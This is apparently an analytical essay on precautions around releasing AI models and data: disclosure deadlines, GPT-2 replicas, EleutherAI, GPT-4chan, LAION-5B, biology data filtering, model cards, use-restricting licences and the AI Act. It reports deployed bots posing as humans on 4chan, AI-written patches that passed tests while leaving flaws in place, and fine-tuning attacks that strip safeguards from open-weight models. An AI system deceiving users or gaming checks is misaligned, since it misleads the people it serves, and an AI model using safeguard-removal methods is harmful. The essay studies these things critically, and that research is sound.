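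Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes a similar case for a faster change. From January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic will allow more time for software that is hard to update, and the new limits don't apply to scanner findings that no person has reviewed.

The case for shorter deadlines depends heavily on how often attackers rediscover a reported flaw, and neither organisation gives a rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in its ledger as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump in duplicates from two to 1,670 in two months is therefore no evidence of rediscovery by outsiders, though Garrity took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first.

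Easier attacks also weaken Project Zero's former argument that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helped attackers, because each report covered only one step of an attack and the other steps took skilled work. If AI can now do much of that work, publishing an unfixed flaw is more dangerous, and so is keeping it secret. Vendors raised this concern with Project Zero, which is why it is shortening the deadline in stages. They also warned that companies might fix flaws that have a deadline before worse ones that don't, or give up on a deadline they could not meet.

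Vendors would have to fix flaws much faster. Of the 57 fixed flaws on Project Zero's 2026 list, 36 took 60 days or less and only 19 took 30 days or less. Open-source projects were the fastest. The Linux kernel, the font library FreeType and the image library libheif fixed ten flaws in at most 31 days each, and FreeType fixed one on the day it was reported. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that open-source vendors patch faster than others.

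Anthropic hopes that AI will speed up repairs too, and sends a suggested patch where it can. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, write patches for six serious and complicated flaws under various conditions. Few patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved, and some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Newer models may do better, and most flaws are simpler than these six, but for now a maintainer has to check a patch that arrives with a report.

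Linux and FreeType show that 30 days can be enough when reports arrive a few at a time. Volunteers have more trouble with a large number of reports than with a short deadline. Suppose two volunteers can each fix one flaw a week. If they receive eight reports at once, they finish in four weeks and meet even a 30-day deadline. If they receive 40, they need 20 weeks, and about 15 flaws will miss a 90-day deadline, while about 32 will miss a 30-day one.

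A deadline also persuades only people who can act on it. A large company that misses one can hire engineers, but a volunteer who already works every evening can only work faster by checking less, or stop accepting reports. Anthropic seems to have recognised this. In November it admitted that some of its most serious reports had passed the old 90-day limit without being published, and gave those maintainers another 30 days. The extension was considerate, but maintainers may reasonably expect the next deadline to slip as well. Anthropic has also promised to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending many findings to one project, which would probably help a small project more than a longer deadline.

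## Release decisions by independent groups: GPT-2 replicas, LAION and EleutherAI

Nobody can recall a harmful model or dataset after its release, whereas a maintainer who misses a disclosure deadline can still publish the fix a week later. Since 2019, several people outside the frontier labs have made release decisions in public and explained them in writing, and their explanations give some idea of what persuaded them.

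### A student's replica of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss how to publish such work. Some people disagreed with the decision. That same month, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the research and teaching group fast.ai, set out a case for release.

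Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a replica that spring. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that it took him about 200 hours and €600 to €800. Google provided the expensive part, a large cluster of its AI chips, through a research programme that did not ask him for formal qualifications. On 6 June Leahy announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He also posted an 11,000-word essay defending the plan, asked readers to argue with him, and read every reply. Many of the replies, perhaps most, supported him.

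Three people from OpenAI then talked to Leahy for an hour. He found them respectful and learned that the company had discussed the decision far more than its announcement suggested. He still planned to release the model, but changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Leahy gave his reasons on 13 June in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he now thought somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that the field needed accepted safety norms before then. Researchers' careers can depend on publishing first, so if colleagues ridicule anyone who delays a release, everyone will rush to publish. Leahy concluded that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns even when those concerns turn out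 to be wrong. Publishing the replica over OpenAI's objection would have set the opposite example.

So Leahy took a precaution without accepting that this model was dangerous. He also gave up little by taking it, because the replica was much worse than he had thought. He had tested it partly on text from its own training data. With OpenAI's help he measured it again and published the results in *Addendum*. The scores are perplexities, which measure how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means roughly that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

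| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's replica |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had already released. In a comment he wrote that the failure had at first made him more inclined to publish, since most of the safety worries no longer applied. He withheld the model because another developer might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one, and because releasing it would undermine his message. He called the decision mostly symbolic. He had already published his training code and a model slightly larger than the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

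This makes the case weak evidence that an argument would stop someone with a working and dangerous model, but better evidence about what kind of conversation helps. Readers disagreed at the time over whether Leahy had yielded to the argument or to the attention of people he admired. The OpenAI staff had given him plenty of attention without changing his decision, so the argument about norms probably mattered, though he might not have listened to it from someone who insulted him. Shlegeris contacted him only because Leahy had announced the plan, and nobody can intervene this way when a developer uploads a model without warning.

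### OpenGPT-2

In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a working 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They estimated that training used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google's programme had again donated.

They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to reproduce. Two students with no experience of language models had reproduced many of its results, so a great many others could too. They also cited research showing that large language models are the best tool for detecting text that such models write. On this view, keeping the model private would barely slow attackers, while publishing it would help people trying to catch them.

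The argument about detection is reasonable, but the one about cost is weaker than Gokaslan and colleagues thought. A spammer in 2019 was unlikely to have $50,000 of donated computing and the skills of a Brown master's student, and after the release, spammers needed neither. The group had also tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and got no answer, whereas OpenAI had contacted Leahy almost immediately. It is unclear whether a conversation would have changed the group's decision.

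OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November, so even if Leahy's replica had worked, withholding it would have kept such a model from the public for less than two months. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay by Jack Clark, one of the people who had talked to Leahy. Clark compared the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about the future and still get the timing wrong. According to a post that Willison reproduces, by January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a model of GPT-2's standard in about three hours for $73, compared with an estimated $43,000 in 2019. Withholding such a model delays access to it, but the delay does little good unless someone uses the time.

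### EleutherAI's case for releasing large models

In July 2020, a year after deciding not to publish, Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, and release it for free. The group released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. Stella Biderman, who now leads EleutherAI, told a US Senate forum that its founders believed OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had stifled research on what such models could do and where they were biased.

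People raised safety concerns about the project many times. By July 2021, as InfoQ (2021) reported, Leahy had published a reply on the group's blog. In it EleutherAI gave three reasons for release:

- Some safety research requires direct access to a large model's parameters, and researchers without much money couldn't otherwise get it. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so models of that size were a fairly safe place to start.
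- More than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had occurred when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that simply making a known design bigger would work. Well-funded groups in several countries were already building their own.
- Withholding language models would not protect public debate from disinformation, since troll farms are cheap and recommendation algorithms do more harm. EleutherAI compared the models to Photoshop, which society had learned to live with.

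The first reason has held up well, and the data-filtering study described below is an example of such research. The second relies on EleutherAI's assumption that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause over 99% of the damage and could afford to build a model themselves. If a larger share comes from people with little money or skill, a free model makes a real difference to them. EleutherAI's 99% figure for GPT-3's paper is also a guess.

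EleutherAI did rule out releasing a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what such a system might do. A model that large would be 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, so the limit never constrained anything the group built. The principle resembles the one that had persuaded Leahy in 2019, except that he thought the field should practise caution on harmless models, while EleutherAI reserved it for models that might be dangerous.

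### GPT-4chan

GPT-J soon provided a test of the argument about who causes harm. On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about a version of it he had trained on posts from /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan known for racism and other abuse. According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, Kilcher's bots had posted there over 30,000 times in a few days without telling users they were talking to a machine. He put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download. He warned in its documentation that it would very likely produce hate speech and recommended against using it without strict limits.

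The objections began within hours. On Hugging Face, KCramer asked in *Decision to Post* why Kilcher had deployed the bots, and Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a safety researcher and doctor, argued that the model should not be freely available. Oakden-Rayner pointed out that medical researchers often have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement before they can use sensitive data. Kilcher responded by asking for one concrete harm that would not be possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. It was fair to ask how much the release added, but as The Gradient replied, his model, unlike GPT-J, was ready to produce abuse, so releasing it saved an abuser some work.

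Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, disapproved of the experiment but at first refused to remove the model. The company only disabled the feature that let visitors try it on the website. Delangue thought researchers could learn from the model, partly because it had beaten GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. The Gradient noted that all of these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, so the result meant little. As complaints continued, staff rushed out a feature for restricting access to a model, applied it to this one, and soon disabled downloads altogether.

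By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and at least one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive. The restriction made the model harder to find, but anyone determined to get it still could.

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the bots, and hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it. Hugging Face had already cut off access, so the statement can't have caused that. At most it showed other developers what many of their colleagues would not tolerate, and nobody has measured whether it deterred anyone. It probably had little influence on Kilcher, who had often criticised AI ethics researchers and whose viewers mostly liked the video. Oakden-Rayner received a stream of transphobic abuse for speaking out.

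The few people who complained directly to the host achieved more than the hundreds who signed. Delaying the release might have achieved even more. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face beforehand to discuss how to publish the model, but the access feature wasn't ready. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later said the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

### LAION-5B

In March 2022 LAION, a German nonprofit run largely by volunteers, released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of the list to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. LAION did not host the images, so anyone who wanted to train on them had to download them from the original websites.

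In October 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined LAION's dataset of 400 million images and found pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs. Five months later LAION released a dataset more than ten times as large. It had tried to screen out illegal images automatically and labelled images that were probably unsafe, but left most of the filtering to users. Their warning may have encouraged LAION to add the labels, but it did not delay the release or lead LAION to check the links against child-protection organisations' lists of known abuse images.

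In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION's data for child sexual abuse material. He could not legally download suspected images to look at them, so he used services that compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the matches. In December he reported 3,226 suspected entries, about 1,000 of which outside experts had confirmed. LAION withdrew both datasets that week.

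LAION took more than eight months to produce a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, which it released on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion links. It had compared the original with lists from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, and had deleted 2,236 matching links. Many of these were probably dead already.

Those 2,236 links made up about one in 2.6 million of the links in LAION-5B. Someone who checked 10,000 random images would have had a 0.4% chance of finding even one, so ordinary spot checks were very unlikely to reveal the problem. LAION needed the fingerprint lists, which their owners don't publish. Critics had told LAION for two years that its data was harmful, but it acted within days once somebody confirmed a specific crime. It could repair the dataset once the organisations with the lists agreed to help.

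The repair did not change copies that people had already downloaded or models that developers had trained on the original. LAION asked users to switch to the new version but could not force them to.

### Filtering hazardous biology from training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites the LAION audits, among other evidence, to show that training data contains harmful content. The project, a collaboration between EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, focused instead on text about dangerous biology. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model trained without such text would still lack that knowledge after release, even if someone tried to teach it.

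The usual safeguards come after training, when developers teach a finished model to refuse harmful requests or try to suppress what it knows. On an open-weight model, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or further training, normally undo this. O'Brien and colleagues removed the knowledge beforehand, in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data. More than 90% passed at this stage.
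2. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, read the rest and judged whether each contained the unwanted knowledge or just ordinary biology.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different versions of the data. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist had caught, about 8% of the total. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used for training, so a group spending a hypothetical $100,000 on training would pay about $830 more, plus the cost of labelling examples for the classifier.

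The researchers measured the effect with a public test of biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They performed about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the added safeguards but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A startup adapting an open model for its own product could therefore undo added safeguards without meaning to.

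The attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips, which many people could afford to rent. The researchers argue that an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material, since the test and documents they used had cost over $200,000 to create. This argument holds better in some fields than in others. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of much smaller biological models. Fine-tuning on sequences from the missing viral families restored the lost performance for about $80.

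Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding a safeguard after training prevented this, but fine-tuning the model and supplying the passage together defeated every defence they tried. Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data sometimes ended up with models that were easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can only learn from a few documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness. They tested only one size of model, and none of their models was a finished chatbot.

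### Whether other developers have adopted it

O'Brien and colleagues published the work at ICLR in 2026, and other researchers have received it well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls data curation the leading measure to take before a model exists, but warns against relying on curation alone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering as safer than adding safeguards later, but hard to get right for knowledge that has both good and bad uses.

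As of late 2026, no other open developer appears to have announced a general-purpose language model trained with this filter or a close equivalent. The developers of two open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out viral data, but they did so independently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an approach that is probably closer to normal practice. Beam's developers removed pornography and sensitive personal information from the training data, and left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future models.

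Developers may also filter data without giving details. EleutherAI's blog post on the study says OpenAI reported filtering data for its open-weight model GPT-OSS, but complains that no company has described its method, how much it removed or what difference this made. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model openly. Without details of the method and results, outsiders can't tell how thorough the filtering was.

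The computing requirements are too small to explain the slow uptake. A more likely reason is that only groups that train a model from scratch can use the method, and most outside practitioners adapt someone else's model. Groups that train from scratch must decide months before release which texts to remove, and researchers still don't know exactly which texts produce which abilities. No customer or law seems to require the method either.

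Filtering a shared dataset might spread a precaution to more developers than persuading each one separately. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several open projects that have published their data curation methods. If the groups behind such datasets removed hazardous biology by default, everyone who trained on them would get the precaution. Re-LAION-5B is already filtered this way for abuse images.

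### Whether openness makes AI safer

Many people who release open models believe that openness is itself a precaution. In October 2023 more than 1,800 people signed a letter from Mozilla and Columbia University that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. On 19 November 2024 the two organisations brought over 45 experts together in San Francisco to work out what this meant in practice. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this meeting, known as the Columbia Convening.

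François and colleagues argue that independent researchers need a model's parameters to study how it works internally and to run safety measurements that a company's paid interface doesn't support. Having the parameters also lets developers choose their own safeguards, adapt them to languages and cultures that a large company might neglect, and know that the model won't change overnight. The group also argues that safety depends as much on the whole system around a model as on the model itself, so many people need to be able to work on it. They quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which says security experts generally think that publishing tools usable for both attack and defence helps defenders more, since attackers will often get hold of them anyway.

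LAION is a good example of why publishing training data can help. Thiel could search LAION-5B for links to illegal images because LAION had published the dataset, while nobody outside a company can search its private training data. A closed dataset might contain just as many such links without anyone finding out.

François and colleagues also admit to large gaps, with few safety tests for languages other than English and few defences for AI agents. Companies that sell access to closed models usually include some safety filters, but people who download open models have to find and install their own. The researchers write that developers often adopt safeguards to protect their reputation where laws are unsettled, and that making the tools easier to use would also encourage adoption. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that release open models, including Meta, Mistral,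 Hugging Face and EleutherAI. They therefore had a reason to find the argument convincing, though this doesn't make it wrong.

The main reply is that openness can't be reversed. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". This makes the comparison with security tools weaker for biological risks than for software risks, because companies can patch a weakness that a published tool exposes, but there is no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a new virus. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, because the models keep getting more capable.

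They want tiered release rather than keeping everything closed. Developers would open a model further as they showed that its risks were under control. A university could first give its model to researchers who apply, much as Oakden-Rayner suggested for GPT-4chan, and publish it six months later if they found nothing alarming. The first stage would keep most of the benefits that François and colleagues describe, since auditors would still have the parameters. But small developers abroad might find it hard to get approved, and the applicants could leak the model.

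Waiting also achieves less when someone else is about to release an equivalent model. Leahy and the Brown students were copying a model that others could copy too, so neither decision mattered for long. Waiting would achieve much more if a group's model could do something dangerous that no public model could do yet, but that group would also give up the most attention by waiting.

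## Model cards, licences and the EU AI Act on Hugging Face

Yannic Kilcher put his warning about GPT-4chan in its model card, the document that developers publish with a model on Hugging Face. Anyone who uploads a model there can describe its risks in the card and choose a licence that forbids harmful uses. Both steps are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act now also gives some of these developers legal duties. Model pages are public, so researchers can count how many developers take these steps, which is rarely possible with precautions taken by individuals and small teams.

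### What a model card asks for

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, when they worked at Google. A complete card explains how the developer trained the model, how well it did in tests, what it is for, where it fails, how much carbon dioxide the training produced, and how to run and cite it. The developer can also list uses to avoid, such as screening job applicants.

Nobody reviews a model card before it goes online, and a hobbyist's main reason to write one is to attract users. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who build software with them. Among the software builders, 37.5% rated documentation critical when choosing a model, and only model size scored higher. But people choosing a model mostly want to know whether it will work, so a hobbyist has more reason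 to write clear instructions than to describe misuse.

### The 2022 count and a trial

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of model cards, used data from October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Of the 74,970 models then on Hugging Face, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

Most developers described how they had made the model and left out what could go wrong. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Of the sections on uses that developers had filled in, 8.1% discussed misuse or unsuitable uses. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling.

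Only 639 cards (2%) covered environmental impact, and two model-training tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, generated 542 of those sections automatically. A default can therefore supply information that very few people would type themselves. It worked here because a program can estimate the emissions of a training run it has managed, though it can't measure what a stranger might do with the model.

Liang and colleagues also ran a trial to test whether a good card attracts users. They picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each, taking 40 minutes per card on average. They uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

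In the second batch, average weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models, so the new cards apparently made no difference. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were subject to the same holiday. The trial is weak evidence that cards increase downloads, and a larger trial could easily find a smaller effect or none.

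The trial only measured downloads, not whether people who read the new cards used the models more carefully, so it can't show that cards make anything safer. Extra downloads of a risky model would be a bad result. The new cards contained instructions as well as warnings, so any extra users may have come for the instructions. An outsider wrote the cards, so the trial doesn't show how to persuade a model's owner to write one.

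### Why later counts differ so much

Later studies of risk information in model cards seem to contradict each other. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined all the cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026.

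| Date and sample | What the researchers looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, all 32,111 cards | A limitations section | 17.4% |
| October 2022, the 100 most-downloaded models with cards | A limitations section | 39% |
| July 2024, all 461,181 cards | A section on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or similar | 14% |
| January 2026, the 500 most-downloaded models | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |

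The 75.2% covers only the most popular models, which come disproportionately from companies with staff to write documentation. In 2022 the most popular models were already more than twice as likely as others to have a limitations section. The figure therefore does not mean that developers in general became five times more careful in 18 months. Even if all 500 models had excellent risk sections, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the July 2024 figure for the whole platform.

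Popularity does not seem to cause better documentation, though. Within the top 500, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety vocabulary a card contained. The developer's identity mattered more. Meta and Google used a lot of this vocabulary, while Alibaba used little in the cards for its very popular Qwen models. So a hobbyist whose model becomes popular won't necessarily add a risk section to its card.

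The 75.2% also seems to depend on a generous definition. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for a list of words that included "capabilities", "environment", "availability" and "security". A card that mentions a model's coding capabilities or explains how to set up a programming environment would match. "Capabilities" was also on the list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, which may be why 256 of the 500 models matched that category. Rao and colleagues looked for actual sections, which is a stricter test.

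Copying has the opposite effect and inflates the 14%. Rao and colleagues found 64,116 cards with a risk-related section, but 96% of those sections duplicated another card's word for word. That left 2,672 different texts, each appearing on 24 cards on average. If a company writes a careful risk section and 23 people upload compressed versions of its model with the same card, the count rises by 24 even though only one developer has thought about the risks.

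Copying the original model's warnings is reasonable for a compressed version, which has much the same flaws, but less reasonable after fine-tuning. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry study that found some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than the original to produce toxic text. For those models, a warning copied from the original would badly understate the risk.

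The 2,672 distinct texts are 0.6% of all the cards, which is probably the best available estimate of how often somebody wrote a new risk section, though it counts some lightly edited copies as new. However, many of the other models didn't need a risk section, and nobody has estimated how many needed one.

### Why developers leave risks out

Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had documented generative AI models on Hugging Face or GitHub. Some worked in companies or universities, and others worked on their own. The interviewees gave several reasons for writing little about risks.

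One problem was that nobody seemed to read the documentation. A developer on an academic team had documented ethical considerations at length but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations. Another developer's team had removed data whose owners had opted out and had tried to provoke the model into harmful answers. Users told them that documenting this was good but unnecessary. A third developer said that users of his storytelling model skipped the card and asked him questions on Discord, a chat service.

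Developers also left out whatever they found hard to measure. One tested a model for bias because an established test was easy to add to the code, but did not report how often the model made things up because few companies published results for that. Another thought that toxicity, like sarcasm, depended too much on culture to measure. Tests for toxicity across cultures exist, so the developer's not knowing about them may have been part of the difficulty.

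Some developers had commercial or legal reasons for disclosing little. One asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. A developer at a startup admitted the company could probably test for bias and invented facts, but it wanted to advertise the model's efficiency first. Others kept descriptions of their training data vague because some of it was copyrighted. Several thought risk was someone else's responsibility. One saw no need to report bias because the training data was public and other people were presumably checking it, and another told users to test the model themselves.

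These accounts can't show how common each reason is. Tang and colleagues recruited people who had already written documentation, many of them for popular models, so the group was probably more diligent than average. But the reasons are plausible, and most don't involve disagreement about the risks. An ethics team wrote the risk section for the developer whose team had tested its model so thoroughly. Ajibode and colleagues likewise found that time pressure and technical difficulty contributed to incomplete cards. Practical help might therefore improve model cards more than further arguments for transparency would.

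Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG to provide such help. It finds similar models, takes the risks described in their cards and in a database of 649 real incidents, and drafts a report that links each risk to a likely use of the model and a way to reduce the risk. In a study with 50 developers, 74% preferred its report to an ordinary card for deciding whether to use a model in hiring. In another study, developers, designers and media workers chose between two models more cautiously when they had these reports. These studies are better evidence than download counts that a good risk section can affect what readers do, although the decisions were hypothetical. Nobody has shown that hobbyists would publish the reports, or check them before publishing.

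### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Open-source licences such as Apache and MIT let people use software for any purpose. A Responsible AI License (RAIL) forbids specific uses. The best-known family, OpenRAIL, lets anyone use, modify and share a model for free if they obey the restrictions and pass them on with any modified version, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains. The version for BLOOM, a multilingual language model released in 2022, forbids using the model to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether somebody will commit a crime. In August 2022, Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* offered similar terms for any AI model.

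These licences spread quickly. Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023) reports that OpenRAIL's share of licensed models and other repositories on Hugging Face rose from 0.5% to 7% between September 2022 and January 2023. Using a somewhat different count, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports a rise from 1% to 10% over the same months, and to 24% (41,700 models) by January 2024.

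The share then fell by half, to 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models in May 2025, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). Open-source licences accounted for 61.5%. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, and the number of models under these licences had risen to nearly 80,000, but other licences had grown faster. A year later, RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) found that OpenRAIL was still the third most common licence family, after Apache and MIT, and that almost 70% of the 2.9 million models had no licence.

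Much of the early growth probably came from people publishing their own versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released under an OpenRAIL licence in 2022. Thousands of people did this. They had to pass on its restrictions, and keeping its licence was the easiest way. McDuff and colleagues found in 2024 that RAIL licences were most common among text-to-image models, which fits this explanation. The share may have fallen later because several popular families of language models, including Qwen and Mistral, used licences without such restrictions.

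Hugging Face may also have made the licence easier to adopt. In *Add explicit reference to the LICENSE*, an employee, multimodalart, offered the owner of one image model a ready-made passage about OpenRAIL for its card. A change to a Hugging Face training script, sayakpaul's *[SDXL DreamBooth LoRA] multiple fixes*, originally had "add automatic licensing" in its title, though the title doesn't specify a licence. Neither example shows how many developers received the licence from a tool. The inherited terms worked somewhat like a default, but no one has measured how much of the growth they caused.

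Some developers chose these licences deliberately. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four who wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it. One said the team lacked the expertise and resources to write a licence. McDuff and colleagues later put a licence generator online, and people used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. That suggests real interest, but the number is small compared with the tens of thousands of models that have a RAIL licence.

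A licence is only a precaution if it affects what users do, and there is little evidence that use restrictions have that effect. McDuff and colleagues, who support such restrictions, wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking adherence were "severely lacking". A scanner can sometimes detect that a program contains a certain model, but not that someone uses it to harass people. A student who releases a model has no practical way to find out how people use it. There seems to be no public example of a developer enforcing a RAIL licence's use restrictions.

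Chae and colleagues also doubt that a court would enforce such restrictions in every case. Licences rely largely on copyright, which may not cover a model's parameters because no human wrote them. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making users agree to them. Chae and colleagues found a use policy for only 106 of the 500 most popular models.

Restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on one another's work. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced families of models on Hugging Face and found that when a licence changed between a model and its descendants, it usually went from restrictive to permissive. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) followed models into applications and found that only 0.4% of the applications kept a licence written specifically for machine learning, while permissive licences carried over in 91.9% of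 cases. An application with an MIT licence isn't necessarily harmful, but its users may never learn which uses the model's developer prohibited.

These licences may still influence companies whose lawyers read them, since such companies have something to lose, but an unenforced clause is unlikely to deter someone who wants to generate fake news or harass an ex-partner.

### The AI Act's trace on the platform

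Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the AI Act. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) looked for signs that developers on Hugging Face had responded. They collected over 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and demonstration apps in September 2026 and searched for the Act's name, abbreviation and number. They read the 2,000 matches and removed irrelevant ones, many of which came from projects on the Arosi language, whose language code, "aia", matches the Act's abbreviation.

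That left 1,394 cards, or 0.033%. Of these, 1,129 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners wrote that their model complied with the Act, and others wrote that EU users were responsible for obeying it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that the statements mostly concerned who was responsible and rarely explained how anyone had complied. Most of the remaining cards were for tools or collections of text about the Act.

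Nine cards contained arguments that the Act didn't apply. One owner reasoned that a model trained with less than 10^23 operations could not be general-purpose. That threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidance, not the Act.

Public criticism was just as rare. Only 41 discussions on the platform mentioned the Act in a relevant way, and in 15 of them a user accused somebody of a possible violation. A single user started ten of those 15. Other people reported that user as spam in three of those discussions, and owners hid two.

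The clearest change in practice was the withdrawal of two older image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. Their owner announced that it had deprecated them, partly to tidy up its range of models and partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. The law therefore seems to have influenced at least one release decision, though the owner might have retired the models soon anyway. It also isn't clear that the withdrawal made anybody safer, since a company can retire an old model to avoid paperwork without having found it dangerous.

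The lack of any mention of the AI Act in the other 99.967% of cards doesn't show that their publishers are breaking the law. Most people who publish a small or lightly fine-tuned model have no duties as providers of general-purpose AI, and the Act doesn't require those who do to name it in a card. A company could publish everything required on its own website, or describe its training data in the card without using the words "AI Act", and the search would miss it. Some duties had also not taken effect for everyone. Providers of generative systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking their output in a machine-readable way.

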